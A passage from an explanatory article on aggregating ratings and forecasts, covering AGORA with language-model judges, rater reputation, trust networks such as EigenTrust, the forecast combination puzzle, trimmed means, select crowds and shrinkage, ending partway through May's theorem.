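Ahn tested AGORA with language models as the raters. In each of 100 trials, five models picked at random from ten rated news summaries, chat replies or translations. Ahn measured success by the rank correlation between the combined scores and people's ratings of the same items. This correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The trimmed average drops the highest and the lowest of the five ratings.

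| Method | Summaries: 50 items | All 1,600 | Chat replies: 50 items | All 360 | Translations: 50 items | All 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Trimmed average | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

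AGORA did best in every column, and it beat the simple average in at least 95% of the trials for each kind of item. The improvements were small, between 0.005 and 0.027. The trimmed average, which needs no estimation, achieved about two thirds of the gain on the 50 summaries. On the 50 translations, leaving out the model that agreed least with the others scored 0.452, slightly better than AGORA.

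These results are stronger evidence than a smaller spread, because the human ratings were not used to set the weights. People and language models may still make the same mistakes, such as rating a fluent summary highly when it leaves out the main point.

With 50 items, Dawid-Skene did worse than the simple average on all three kinds of item, but with all the items it did better. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene estimates 20 error rates for each rater, while AGORA estimates five numbers. Dawid-Skene also ignores the order of the scale, so it has to learn separately that confusing 4 with 5 is a smaller mistake than confusing 4 with 1. In one of Ahn's calculations for a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene needs about 12 times as many items as AGORA to keep its loss of accuracy equally small.

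Ahn also works out how many items the method needs before it becomes more accurate than the simple average. Estimating the weights reduces accuracy by an amount inversely proportional to the number of items. Ignoring the differences between raters reduces accuracy by a fixed amount, which grows with the square of $\delta$, the standard deviation of the raters' reliabilities divided by their mean. Setting the two losses equal gives a break-even number of items proportional to $1/\delta^2$.

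For example, suppose five raters' scores have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the true quality. The break-even is about 27 items by Ahn's formula. If the correlations run from 0.5 to 0.7 instead, the variation is half as large and the break-even is four times as high, at about 109. In simulations of the first panel, the estimated weights beat the simple average 47% of the time with 25 items and 96% of the time with 100. These figures assume that the raters' errors are independent.

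### When most raters make the same mistake

Suppose Ana is right about fake reviews 90% of the time. Ben is right 70% of the time, and Carl copies all of Ben's answers. Ana agrees with each of them on 66% of the reviews, and Ben and Carl agree on all of them. The three products for the agreement formula are 0.32, 0.32 and 1, so $s_A^2 = 0.32 \times 0.32 / 1$. This makes $s_A$ 0.32 and Ana's estimated competence 66%. Ben's and Carl's estimates are 100%.

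The formula has ranked the raters backward. A site that used these estimates would ignore Ana and follow Ben, so it would be right 70% of the time when it could have been right 90%. A simple majority would also follow Ben and Carl, but without estimating that two of the raters are infallible. More reviews would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking, because the agreement rates in the example are already exact.

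This can happen even when raters don't copy each other. Several may have learned from the same textbook, fallen for the same trick, or voted with the same political side. Whatever the cause, they agree more than chance would predict, and the algorithm's assumptions allow no explanation except that they are good raters.

Extra independent raters can reveal when two raters are copying, because the two agree with each other far more than their agreement with everyone else would predict. CARE, one of the newer methods that look for such patterns, matched or beat the simple average on most of Ahn's tests but never beat AGORA. AGORA assumes independent raters, yet it beat the simple average in about 96% of the trials in which two of the five models came from the same family, such as two from OpenAI. This suggests that a little dependence between raters does no great harm to AGORA's advantage over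 the simple average, although shared errors hurt the simple average too.

When most raters share an error, the outliers are the people who got it right, and each round takes weight away from them. If all the raters share the error, their ratings look exactly as they would if the error were the truth, so only information from outside the panel can reveal it. Ahn acknowledges that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share, and recommends using it to complement human evaluation in high-stakes settings, not to replace it. Van Der Ark and colleagues call the hidden quantity in their model a "consensus rating", and all of these methods estimate a consensus.

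## Is a rater's reputation a good guide to reliability?

An organizer who has no check questions can still use reputation, since most raters have one of some kind. A grant agency can look up which raters are professors and how often other scientists cite them. A website can use badges and the points users earn when others vote for their posts. A panel can ask its members how much they trust one another. All of these are easy to turn into weights, but the weights only help if raters with good reputations are more accurate.

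### The cost of an uninformative weight

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are equally accurate and their errors are independent, but Ana has an impressive title and gets a weight of 0.6, while the other two get 0.2 each. If each rater's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the weighted average is

$$(0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2)\,\sigma^2 = 0.44\,\sigma^2$$

Equal weights would give a variance of $0.333\,\sigma^2$, so the extra weight given for the title raises the variance by 32%. The weighted average of the three raters is about as precise as a simple average of 2.3 raters. If the raters differ in reliability but each is equally likely to hold the title, the variance still rises by 32% on average.

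These weights would be ideal if Ana were three times as precise as each of the others, and they beat equal weights only if she is more than 1.75 times as precise. An elite reviewer on Yelp was worth about 1.2 ordinary ones. Giving one elite reviewer three times the weight of each of two ordinary reviewers would make the variance 21% higher than with equal weights, even though the badge is somewhat informative.

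### Titles, experience and the opinion of colleagues

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether experts know who among them is accurate. It ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. After brief introductions, each participant privately scored everyone in the room, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do on test questions. An expert's status was the average score the others gave them. The participants then answered five to ten factual questions, discussed their answers and answered again.

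The experts agreed about status. The scores they gave themselves correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 with the scores their colleagues gave them, even in workshops where most people were strangers and had heard only a one-minute introduction. Status also rose with years of experience. But its correlation with accuracy ranged from -0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from -0.12 to 0.47 afterward, where a positive value means that higher-status experts were more accurate. None of these correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

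That is slightly too strong, because the workshops had only 13 to 25 people each, so only correlations above roughly 0.4 to 0.55 would have been significant. Across all six workshops, higher-status experts were slightly more accurate, with an average correlation of about 0.18 both before and after the discussion. Five to ten questions also measure accuracy poorly, which makes any real link look weaker. Status probably predicts accuracy slightly, but a correlation of 0.18 explains only about 3% of the variation in accuracy between people, far too little to justify large weights.

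In five of the six workshops, the group's average after discussion was about as accurate as the highest-status person's answers, or more accurate. The comparison seems to use that person's answers from before the discussion. This favors the group, because discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop.

Other panels give similar results:

- *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* covers 76 people who estimated quantities for the Great Barrier Reef. Title, age and type of employer made no clear difference to performance, though people who had published at least one paper or report were somewhat better calibrated.
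- In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants forecast which research findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. Education, publications and experience showed no link with accuracy. Scores on a numeracy test did, with a moderate correlation.
- *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compares forecasts about studies in a researcher's own specialty with forecasts about other cancer studies. The average penalty was 0.61 for the specialists and 0.52 for the others (lower is better). The difference could be luck, but the specialists were also more optimistic that the results would reproduce.

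Experience seems to help in some jobs. In *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment*, people with longer careers judged the quality of a medicinal fruit more accurately, while education and type of work made no difference. Burgman and colleagues point out that weather forecasters also improve with experience, because they learn within days whether they were right. Someone who predicts the spread of a new plant disease may wait years to find out, and can become senior in the meantime without becoming more accurate.

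### Citations

Citations are a more objective sign of standing than a colleague's impression. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, used them to weight the experts on seven panels about the consequences of nuclear accidents. Each expert's weight was the number of papers by other members of the panel that cited them. The researchers scored the combined panels on check questions, using the Classical Model's product of accuracy and informativeness:

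| Panel | Equal weights | Citation weights | Tested weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.169 |
| Internal radiation dose | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.644 |
| Soil and plants | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Animals | 0.199 | 0.285 | 0.840 |
| Wet deposition | 0.002 | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| Dry deposition | 0.0003 | 0.061 | 0.118 |
| Atmospheric dispersion | 0.064 | 0.124 | 0.382 |

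The tested weights have an unfair advantage here because the analysts set them using the same questions. Citation weights and equal weights can be compared fairly, since neither uses the answers. The paper reports four wins for citation weights. The scores show a fifth, on soil and plants, but all three methods failed badly there.

This is weak evidence for citation weights. Their two biggest wins, on wet and dry deposition, came from the same eight experts with the same citations, so they are closer to one success than two. On early health effects, the most-cited experts tended to do worst, and citation weights scored about 30 times lower than equal weights. When Cooke and colleagues removed that panel's one uncited expert, its accuracy score with tested weights fell from 0.39 to 0.02, so inviting only cited experts would have excluded one of the most useful people. Citations also favor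 older scientists, who have had more time to collect them.

### Points and badges

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users earn reputation points mainly from other users' votes. Wang, German and colleagues, in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, studied 93,053 users with at least 1,000 points, using data from 2017. At the time, users earned 10 points for each upvote on an answer, 5 for each upvote on a question, and another 15 when the asker accepted their answer.

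They found that 13.8% of these users had earned most of their points by asking questions. The typical user got 12% of their points from a single answer, while 35% of their answers earned nothing. One answer with almost 28,000 upvotes brought its author about 279,000 points, more than all but 105 users had in total. Wang and colleagues suggest a "v-index" instead, the largest number $v$ such that a user has $v$ answers with at least $v$ upvotes each. One famous answer would then count for little, but the index still measures popularity. Points also combine all topics, as a Singapore Management University article about the site notes, so an expert in databases may have a high score and know little about web design.

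Points depend heavily on how much people post. Someone who writes 1,000 answers with one upvote each earns ten times as many points as someone who writes 10 answers with 10 upvotes each. Earlier research found that the average man on Stack Overflow has about twice as many points as the average woman. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) inferred users' gender from their names and used language models to judge which answer to a question was best. The models agreed with human judges up to 76% of the time. The study found that men's and women's answers were equally good and that the gap in points came mostly from men's greater activity. Weighting votes by points would therefore give the average man about twice the influence of the average woman without any gain in quality.

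*Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (Obaidi, Qengaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result. Across 59,398 answers to popular questions about Android, the author's reputation correlated at 0.41 with the answer's share of the votes, and the author's badges at 0.27 to 0.34. But votes don't measure whether an answer is correct, and early answers got more of them. Each upvote also adds to the author's reputation, so some of the correlation is automatic. Voters may also favor familiar names, which Obaidi and colleagues suggest testing with experiments that hide the author.

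These studies are all about the quality of people's posts, whereas weighting ratings requires knowing who rates well. A good programmer may well be a good judge of other people's code, but a rating site would have to test that separately.

### Averaging by mutual respect

Instead of relying on points or citations, a group can let its members decide how much weight each of them deserves. DeGroot (1974), in *Reaching a Consensus*, described how a group could reach agreement this way, and the philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed the idea into a theory of rational consensus in a 1981 book. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among everyone in the group, including themselves. They then replace their own opinion with the weighted average of everyone's opinions, and repeat this with the same weights until nobody's opinion changes. If $w_{ij}$ is the weight person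 $i$ gives to person $j$, and $x_j$ is the current opinion of $j$, the new opinion of $i$ is

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl think a restaurant deserves 4, 3 and 1 stars. Ana trusts her own judgment most:

| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Carl | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the first round, Ana moves to 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.6. Ben moves to 2.9 and Carl to 2.3. After the second round they are at 3.40, 2.99 and 2.81, and after the third at 3.30, 3.08 and 3.02. After ten rounds, all three are at 3.20.

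The final opinion is a weighted average of the original ones, 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2. Ana's influence is 0.6 and the others' is 0.2 each. We can find these numbers without going through the rounds, because each person's influence $u_j$ is the weight they get from everyone, multiplied by the influence of whoever gives it:

$$u_j = \sum_i u_i\,w_{ij}$$

For Ana, that is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Mathematicians call a list of numbers with this property a left eigenvector of the table of weights, with an eigenvalue of 1. If everyone gives everyone some weight, exactly one such list adds up to 1, and the group always reaches a consensus.

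Ben and Carl each gave Ana 0.3, so most of her influence comes from the 0.8 she gave herself. If she had given herself 0.5 and the others 0.25 each, her influence would have been 0.375. With 0.9 for herself it would be 0.75, and with 1 she would decide the consensus alone. Her influence doesn't depend on whether she is right. If the three are equally accurate, the consensus they all now believe has the same 32% higher variance as before.

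Lehrer argued that people who give others no weight are dogmatic, and that people who do give them weight must accept the resulting consensus. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, object that someone can respect a colleague's opinion without repeating the averaging. After a few rounds everybody has taken the available information into account, and further rounds reward stubbornness. They also object that the weights have no defined meaning, so nothing justifies choosing this kind of average over another. Repeated geometric averaging, which multiplies opinions instead of adding them, would bring the same three people to 2.86 stars instead of 3.2.

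The second objection can be answered if the weights are precisions. If all three knew how precise everybody was, they would all use the same precision weights and agree on the best weighted average after one round. But then the group needs to know its members' reliability, which is what the weights of respect were supposed to provide.

In a large network, a few people can have too much influence even if nobody is stubborn. Golub and Jackson, in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks*, show that when people average one another's opinions, some networks get close to the truth as they grow and others don't, and that prominent groups can be an obstacle. If everyone listens to one columnist whose influence stays at 0.3, the final opinion can't be more precise than a simple average of the opinions of about 11 equally accurate people, even in a network of a million people.

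### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, applies the same equation to computers that share files with one another, some of which send out fake files. Each computer scores every other by the number of good downloads it has had from it minus the number of bad ones. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the total, so that its trust in all the others adds up to 1. A computer's overall trust, which is the influence $u_j$ again, is the sum of the trust it gets from each of the others, weighted by their own overall trust. Computers can use it to decide where to download from.

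EigenTrust assumes that a computer that provides good files also reports honestly about others. A malicious computer can exploit this by sending good files to earn trust and then vouching for computers that send fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust works well against three kinds of malicious group but poorly against an attack in which two kinds of malicious computer cooperate.

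Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012) point out in *Flow-based reputation* that the scores are only relative. Suppose Alice has had 1,000 transactions each with Bob and Charlie, all neutral except for 1 good one with Bob and 9 with Charlie. She gives Bob a trust score of 0.1 and Charlie 0.9, the same as if the good transactions had numbered 100 and 900. Negative totals of good minus bad transactions also become zero, so a seller with 900 bad transactions and no good ones gets the same score as one with 200 good and 200 bad.

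### When reputation feeds on itself

Reputation can become self-reinforcing if raters are judged against a weighted score. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl judge whether reviews are fake. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, but Ana starts with 0.6 of the total weight because of her title, so the site's verdict always matches hers. If the site then measures reliability by how often people match its verdict, Ana scores 100%, while Ben and Carl each score 58%.

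The records seem to show that Ana deserved her weight. But the site is right 70% of the time, while a simple majority of the three raters would be right 78% of the time.

Check questions would break the loop, since all three raters would score about 70% on them. Without check questions, the site could compare each rater only with the other two. Every pair agrees on 58% of the reviews, so the three would have equal records. This comparison doesn't work if two of the raters copy each other, as Ben and Carl did in an earlier example.

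On a website, votes can also make reputation reinforce itself. Amendola and colleagues cite research that Stack Overflow users are more likely to upvote posts by people with many points, whatever the quality. Those votes bring more points, which may attract more votes. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) describes findings that once an asker had accepted an answer, voters favored it over alternatives that had previously scored as high or higher. It also describes findings that points, scores and accepted marks have misled programmers into using insecure code. Some users form voting rings to upvote one another, according to *Reputation Gaming in Crowd Technical Knowledge Sharing* (2025).

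Newcomers may get less attention too. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that on a similar site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, about one in five questions from people with fewer than 100 points never gets an answer, compared with one in ten from people with at least 10,000. This isn't proof of bias, because experienced users may ask clearer questions. Hiding names and points until after people have voted would remove the direct effect of reputation on votes, though voters may still recognize a well-known author by style.

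In a trust network, two members who trust only each other form a loop that can collect nearly all the trust. Suppose Ana trusts only Ben, and Ben gives 90% of his trust to Ana and 10% to Carl. Carl and Dee trust only each other. In every round, a little trust flows from Ben to Carl and none flows back. Eventually Carl and Dee have nearly all of it, although Ben was the only outsider who trusted either of them, and only a little.

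EigenTrust prevents this with a few pre-trusted members, such as the first computers in the network, which its designers know to be honest. In each round, a fixed share $a$ of all trust goes to them:

$$u_j = (1-a)\sum_i u_i\,w_{ij} + a\,p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is member $j$'s share of the pre-trust. If Ana is the only pre-trusted member and $a$ is 0.1, Carl and Dee get about 30% of the trust instead of all of it. If $a$ is 0.2, they get 15%. In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, the method greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of the computers belonged to a malicious group. The method assumes that no pre-trusted computer belongs to that group. A review site could use raters who have done well on check questions as its pre-trusted members, so that everyone else's reputation would depend at least partly on tested reliability.

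## Why does the simple average so often do as well as estimated weights?

A site has only limited data for learning its weights, whether it uses check questions or agreement between raters. Economists have studied the consequences for more than fifty years, because they often have several forecasts of the same quantity, such as next year's growth. Every past forecast can serve as a check question, so this should be one of the easiest places for estimated weights to beat a simple average.

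### The forecast combination puzzle

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and based the weights on each set's past errors. They found the combination can have a lower average squared error than either set alone. They also derived the formula for the best weights when two forecasts have correlated errors, which we used earlier for Ana and Ben. If the best weights are known exactly, they never do worse on average than equal weights.

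But forecasters have to estimate the weights, and on new data the simple average kept matching or beating the estimated weights. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 publications and concluded that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. In a competition that tested many forecasting methods on 1,001 economic time series, a simple average of methods did better than the one other combination tried. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson later named this pattern the forecast combination puzzle.

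The puzzle is that no method of estimating weights reliably beats the simple average, although in theory good weights should. Some methods have beaten it in individual studies. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two were more accurate overall than the simple average. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, describe a study of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters in which only a few methods beat the simple average. Budescu and Chen also beat it on the bank's forecasts, using their contribution weights.

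### The cost of estimating weights

Suppose Ana and Ben are equally precise, their errors are independent, and each has a noise variance of 1. The best weights are then equal, but the site's operators don't know that, so they test both raters on ten check questions. If the noise is normally distributed, there is a 29% chance that one rater will look at least twice as precise as the other by luck alone. Weighting by estimated precision would then give that rater at least two thirds of the weight and raise the variance of the combined score from 0.5 to at least 0.56.

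Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the simple average's success to error in estimating the weights. When the best weights are equal or nearly equal, estimated weights can improve on the simple average very little and can easily do worse. The loss is usually small, but it can outweigh the gain, which is also small.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out what an uncertain weight costs. If $w$ is Ana's estimated weight, and its error is independent of the ratings that the site is combining, the variance of the score is

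$$\text{variance with } w \text{ fixed at its average} + \text{var}(w)\times\text{var}(r_A - r_B)$$

With ten check questions, Ana's weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so its variance is about 0.023. The difference between her rating and Ben's has a variance of 2. Uncertainty about the weight therefore adds about 0.045 to the combined score's variance of 0.5, an increase of 9%. If the same data affect both the weights and the ratings, the combined score can also be biased, as it was when the lower of two traffic counts got the larger weight.

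Claeskens and colleagues also ran simulations that combined two forecasts of the next number in a series. They estimated the weights from 30 past numbers. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the full formula, which uses the estimated correlation between their errors, had an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights. When one forecast was much more accurate, the formula lowered the variance by up to about 15%.

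Most of the loss in accuracy came from estimating the correlation. When the forecasts were equally accurate, weighting by precision alone was at most about 1.2% worse than equal weighting. In the other 13 settings, precision weights did better than equal weights in ten, while the full formula did worse than equal weights in seven. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring correlations when estimating weights, and Clemen's review reports the same advice from tests on real data. Ignoring correlations loses some accuracy in theory, because forecasters do share errors, but estimating them badly can lose more.

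### How many past items do the weights need?

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, turn this trade-off into a condition. Part of what happens is unpredictable for everybody, such as the effect of an earthquake on next quarter's growth. Call the variance of this unavoidable error $\sigma_\epsilon^2$. No weights can reduce it. The forecasters' own noise gives the simple average a further variance of $V_{\text{avg}}$, and the true best weights would reduce that to $V_{\text{best}}$. With $m$ forecasters and $T$ past items, estimated weights beat the simple average only if

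$$V_{\text{avg}} - V_{\text{best}} > \left(\sigma_\epsilon^2 + V_{\text{best}}\right)\frac{m-1}{T}$$

Estimated weights beat the simple average only when the gain from the true best weights exceeds the estimation error. That error is the total variance under the best weights, multiplied by the number of weights to estimate and divided by the number of past items. There are $m-1$ weights to estimate because the last one follows from the others.

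For the earlier raters, with variances of 0.25, 1 and 4 and an unavoidable error of 1, the gain from the best weights is 0.583 − 0.190 = 0.393. The estimation error is 1.190 × 2/T, which is smaller than the gain once T exceeds about 6. This formula is an approximation that works best for large T, and with bell-shaped errors the exact break-even is about 9 items. In either case, a site could learn useful weights for these raters quickly.

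If the variances are 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the simple average has a variance of 0.3333 and the best weighted average 0.3311, a gain of about 0.0022. The estimation error is 1.331 × 2/T, where T is the number of items, so it takes about 1,200 items for the gain to match the error. Economists who forecast once a quarter would need about 300 years to make that many forecasts.

Adding raters also raises the break-even. With 30 raters, ten of each type in the first example, the gain from weighting shrinks to 0.039 because averaging already removes most of the noise. The site has to estimate 29 weights instead of two. Together, these changes raise the break-even from 6 items to about 750, and all 30 people would have to rate every item. Ahn's break-even for AGORA, which learns without right answers, also depends on how much the raters differ. By Elliott and Liao's formula, a panel with ten check questions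 could improve its point estimates only if its experts differed about as much as the first three raters.

The condition favors estimated weights because it assumes that the forecasters' variances and correlations never change. If they change, old records are partly out of date, and using only recent ones makes T smaller. The analysis also assumes unbiased forecasts, as *From Many Models, One* (2025) points out, so a site would have to correct for leniency first.

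### How much do real forecasters differ?

Elliott and Liao measured how much estimated weights improve on the simple average in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict the US economy every quarter. Using forecasts of real GDP from late 1968 to the end of 2019, they formed all 6,648 possible groups of three people who had forecast more than 40 of the same quarters. Estimated weights always beat the simple average on the data used to set them, because they are chosen to fit those data. On new data, the simple average was better in about half of the groups.

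Many groups have members in common, so these results are much weaker evidence than 6,648 separate tests would be. Still, if the weights had been clearly useful, they would have beaten the simple average in far more than half of the comparisons.

Any two forecasters usually had error variances of about the same size, and all the correlations between their errors were positive, most of them strongly. To leave out the unavoidable error, Elliott and Liao compared each forecast with the prediction of a simple statistical model rather than with the actual outcome. This probably overstates how much error the forecasters share, because news that they all had but the model left out would look like a common mistake. But the actual forecast errors, which include the unavoidable part, were even more strongly correlated.

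They then asked how badly a simple average can do when forecasters have equal variances, positively correlated errors and best weights that are never negative. In the worst case, the best rule drops some of the forecasters and takes a simple average of the rest.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben forecast independently. Carl, Dee and Eve each take the midpoint of Ana's and Ben's forecasts and add errors that are mostly shared among the three. Each of the five forecasts has an error variance of 1. Carl, Dee and Eve add no information, so the best rule averages only Ana's and Ben's forecasts and has an error variance of 0.5. The simple average gives Carl, Dee and Eve 60% of the weight and has an error variance of 0.656.

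Elliott and Liao turned this into a method that looks through the possible subgroups, finds the one whose average did best in the past, and uses that average from then on. They compared it with other methods in simulations with 100 past items and an unavoidable error of 1. These are the average squared errors for five forecasters, each with a variance of 1:

| Method | Three near-copies to drop | Random correlations, best weights never negative | Random correlations, best weights may be negative |
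|---|---|---|---|
| True best weights | 1.500 | 1.463 | 1.404 |
| Simple average | 1.655 | 1.487 | 1.532 |
| Estimated weights | 1.563 | 1.525 | 1.463 |
| Best past subgroup | 1.522 | 1.513 | 1.519 |
| Weights pulled toward equality | 1.642 | 1.486 | 1.530 |

The subgroup method is best in the first column because the simulated forecasters were built to suit it. In the second column, which Elliott and Liao consider the realistic case, the simple average does better than the estimated weights. In the third, the estimated weights do clearly better.

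The case for averaging depends partly on the assumption that the best weights are never negative. The survey supports the assumptions of similar variances and positive correlations, but Elliott and Liao give no evidence from it for the one about weights. The best weights can easily be negative when similar forecasters have strongly correlated errors. The result for the 6,648 groups is better evidence for the simple average than the simulations are, because it doesn't depend on the assumption about weights.

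*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) uses the combined forecast's last error to adjust the next forecast, which deals separately with part of the error that all forecasters share. If the forecasters as a group were too optimistic last quarter, they may still be too optimistic now. With this correction, the best-weights formula became competitive on the professional forecasters' survey.

### Could the tests be too weak?

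Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a rival explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. A study that finds no significant difference between estimated and equal weights may have too little data to detect one.

They simulated a series for which the best weights on two forecasts were 25% and 75%, and tested whether the estimated weights were more accurate than equal weights. They used half of the data to estimate the weights and the other half for the comparison. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the standard test detected the difference less than half of the time. When estimated and equal weights were equally accurate, the test should have wrongly reported a difference about 5% of the time, but it almost never did.

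Frazier and colleagues trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting each forecasting model first and then estimating the weights. As a result, the test statistic doesn't follow the bell curve that the test assumes. They recommend fitting the models and the weights together, and the puzzle disappeared when they did this in an example with daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. The remedy works only for statistical models, because human raters such as restaurant critics can't be refitted.

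Many studies may report a tie because their tests are too weak to detect a difference. But if estimated weights were consistently better, they would have the smaller error in most groups, even if each difference were too small to be significant. The simple average had the smaller error in about half of Elliott and Liao's groups. For human forecasters, then, estimation error is a better explanation than weak tests.

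### Trimmed means and medians

A site can also improve on the simple average without estimating weights. The median and the trimmed mean, which leaves out each item's highest and lowest ratings, need no past records and so avoid the error that comes from estimating weights. For the five experts with one wild estimate of 1,000, both are 11.

When there are no wild ratings, the trimmed mean and the median are less accurate than the simple average. With five equally precise raters and bell-shaped noise, the trimmed mean has a variance about 14% higher than the simple average, and the median about 43% higher. With fat-tailed noise, either can easily have a lower variance than the simple average. Trimming therefore protects against extreme errors with only a small loss of accuracy, but it doesn't help a site that wants to give more influence to its better raters.

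### Select crowds

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, suggest ranking people by past accuracy and taking a simple average of the top few. They tested the idea in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, and found that groups of five were accurate in a wide range of situations.

The method uses past records only to decide who is in the group, so it doesn't have to find the single best person, which is hard even with good records. In the second half of 2005, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters surveyed by *The Wall Street Journal*. In the next half year, he ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation, according to *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an early version of the study.

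A small group also gets most of the benefit of averaging. Jack Soll, one of the researchers, asks his students to guess the value of the nickels that fit in a large water bottle. The correct answer is $69. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business reports that one random guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30.

Suppose 50 raters each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.3. The average of all 50 has an error variance of 0.314. If past records don't predict accuracy, the top five are just five random raters, and their average has a variance of 0.44. Following only the top rater gives a variance of 1. So when the records are bad, a select crowd is less accurate than the whole crowd but much more accurate than one person. To beat the whole crowd, the five need individual error variances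 about 29% lower than the others', if the correlation stays the same.

Professional forecasters seem to differ enough for this to work. When Soll and his colleagues ranked the economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters by their accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten was more accurate than the average of everyone, and adding more forecasters to the ten made it less accurate. Elliott and Liao's estimated weights only tied with the simple average on the same survey, which suggests that a rough ranking can be useful where precise weights are not. However, ten was the best number in hindsight, and a site has to choose the size of its group in advance.

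Ranking raters by individual accuracy doesn't account for the errors they share. Ana, Ben, Carl, Dee and Eve are all equally accurate, so choosing two of them by rank would amount to choosing at random, although only Ana and Ben are worth including.

### Pulling the weights toward equality

Instead of choosing between estimated and equal weights, a site can go part of the way from one to the other. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If $\hat{w}_i$ is a rater's estimated weight and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, the new weight is

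$$w_i = \lambda\,\hat{w}_i + \frac{1-\lambda}{m}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ every rater has the same weight, and with $\lambda = 1$ the estimates stand. Let $G$ be the gain from the true best weights and $C$ the cost of estimation, the two sides of Elliott and Liao's condition. If the estimated weights are right on average, the expected loss compared with the true best weights is

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,G + \lambda^2\,C$$

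Moving the weights only halfway from equal to estimated keeps three quarters of the gain from weighting and adds only a quarter of the error from estimating the weights, because the error grows with the square of the distance from the best weights. For the three raters with variances of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, halfway weights would beat the simple average after about 400 past items instead of 1,200.

The best choice is $\lambda = G/(G+C)$. With 100 past items, $\lambda$ is about 0.94 for the raters with variances of 0.25, 1 and 4, and about 0.08 for the nearly equal ones. A site that knew $G$ could use this $\lambda$ to do at least as well, on average, as with either the simple average or the estimated weights. But $G$ depends on how much the raters differ, which the site is trying to estimate.

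Researchers have therefore developed many ways of deciding how far to shrink weights toward equality. Li and colleagues used imaginary items to give online workers nearly equal weights at first. According to Lee and Lee, Diebold and Pauly used Bayes' rule to pull forecasters' weights toward equality in 1990, and Diebold and Shin's "egalitarian lasso" of 2019 lets a weight differ from the others only if the data support it strongly enough. Lee and Lee's own method starts from the simple average and adds adjustments from individual forecasts only where they reduce the error. It was more accurate than the simple average on monthly data about the US economy.

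Shrinkage can also keep the weights too close to equal. The version Elliott and Liao simulated ended up close to the simple average in all three situations. This was the right choice when the correlations were random and the best weights were never negative, but when three of the five forecasters were near-copies, it captured less than a tenth of the possible gain.

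## What if raters disagree because of taste or politics?

Weighting raters by their accuracy makes sense when they are estimating a fact, but not when they are voting on what they like. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl are voting on whether to have dinner at a Sichuan restaurant, and Carl votes no because he can't stand chili. Whatever his past votes were, they wouldn't justify ignoring this one.

### May's theorem

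In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May worked out which conditions lead to equal votes. Suppose a group has two options, and each member votes for one of them or abstains. May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. Every possible combination of votes has a result, which can be a tie.
2. The result doesn't depend on who cast which vote (anonymity).
3. The rule doesn't favor either option, so if everyone switches sides, the result switches too (neutrality).
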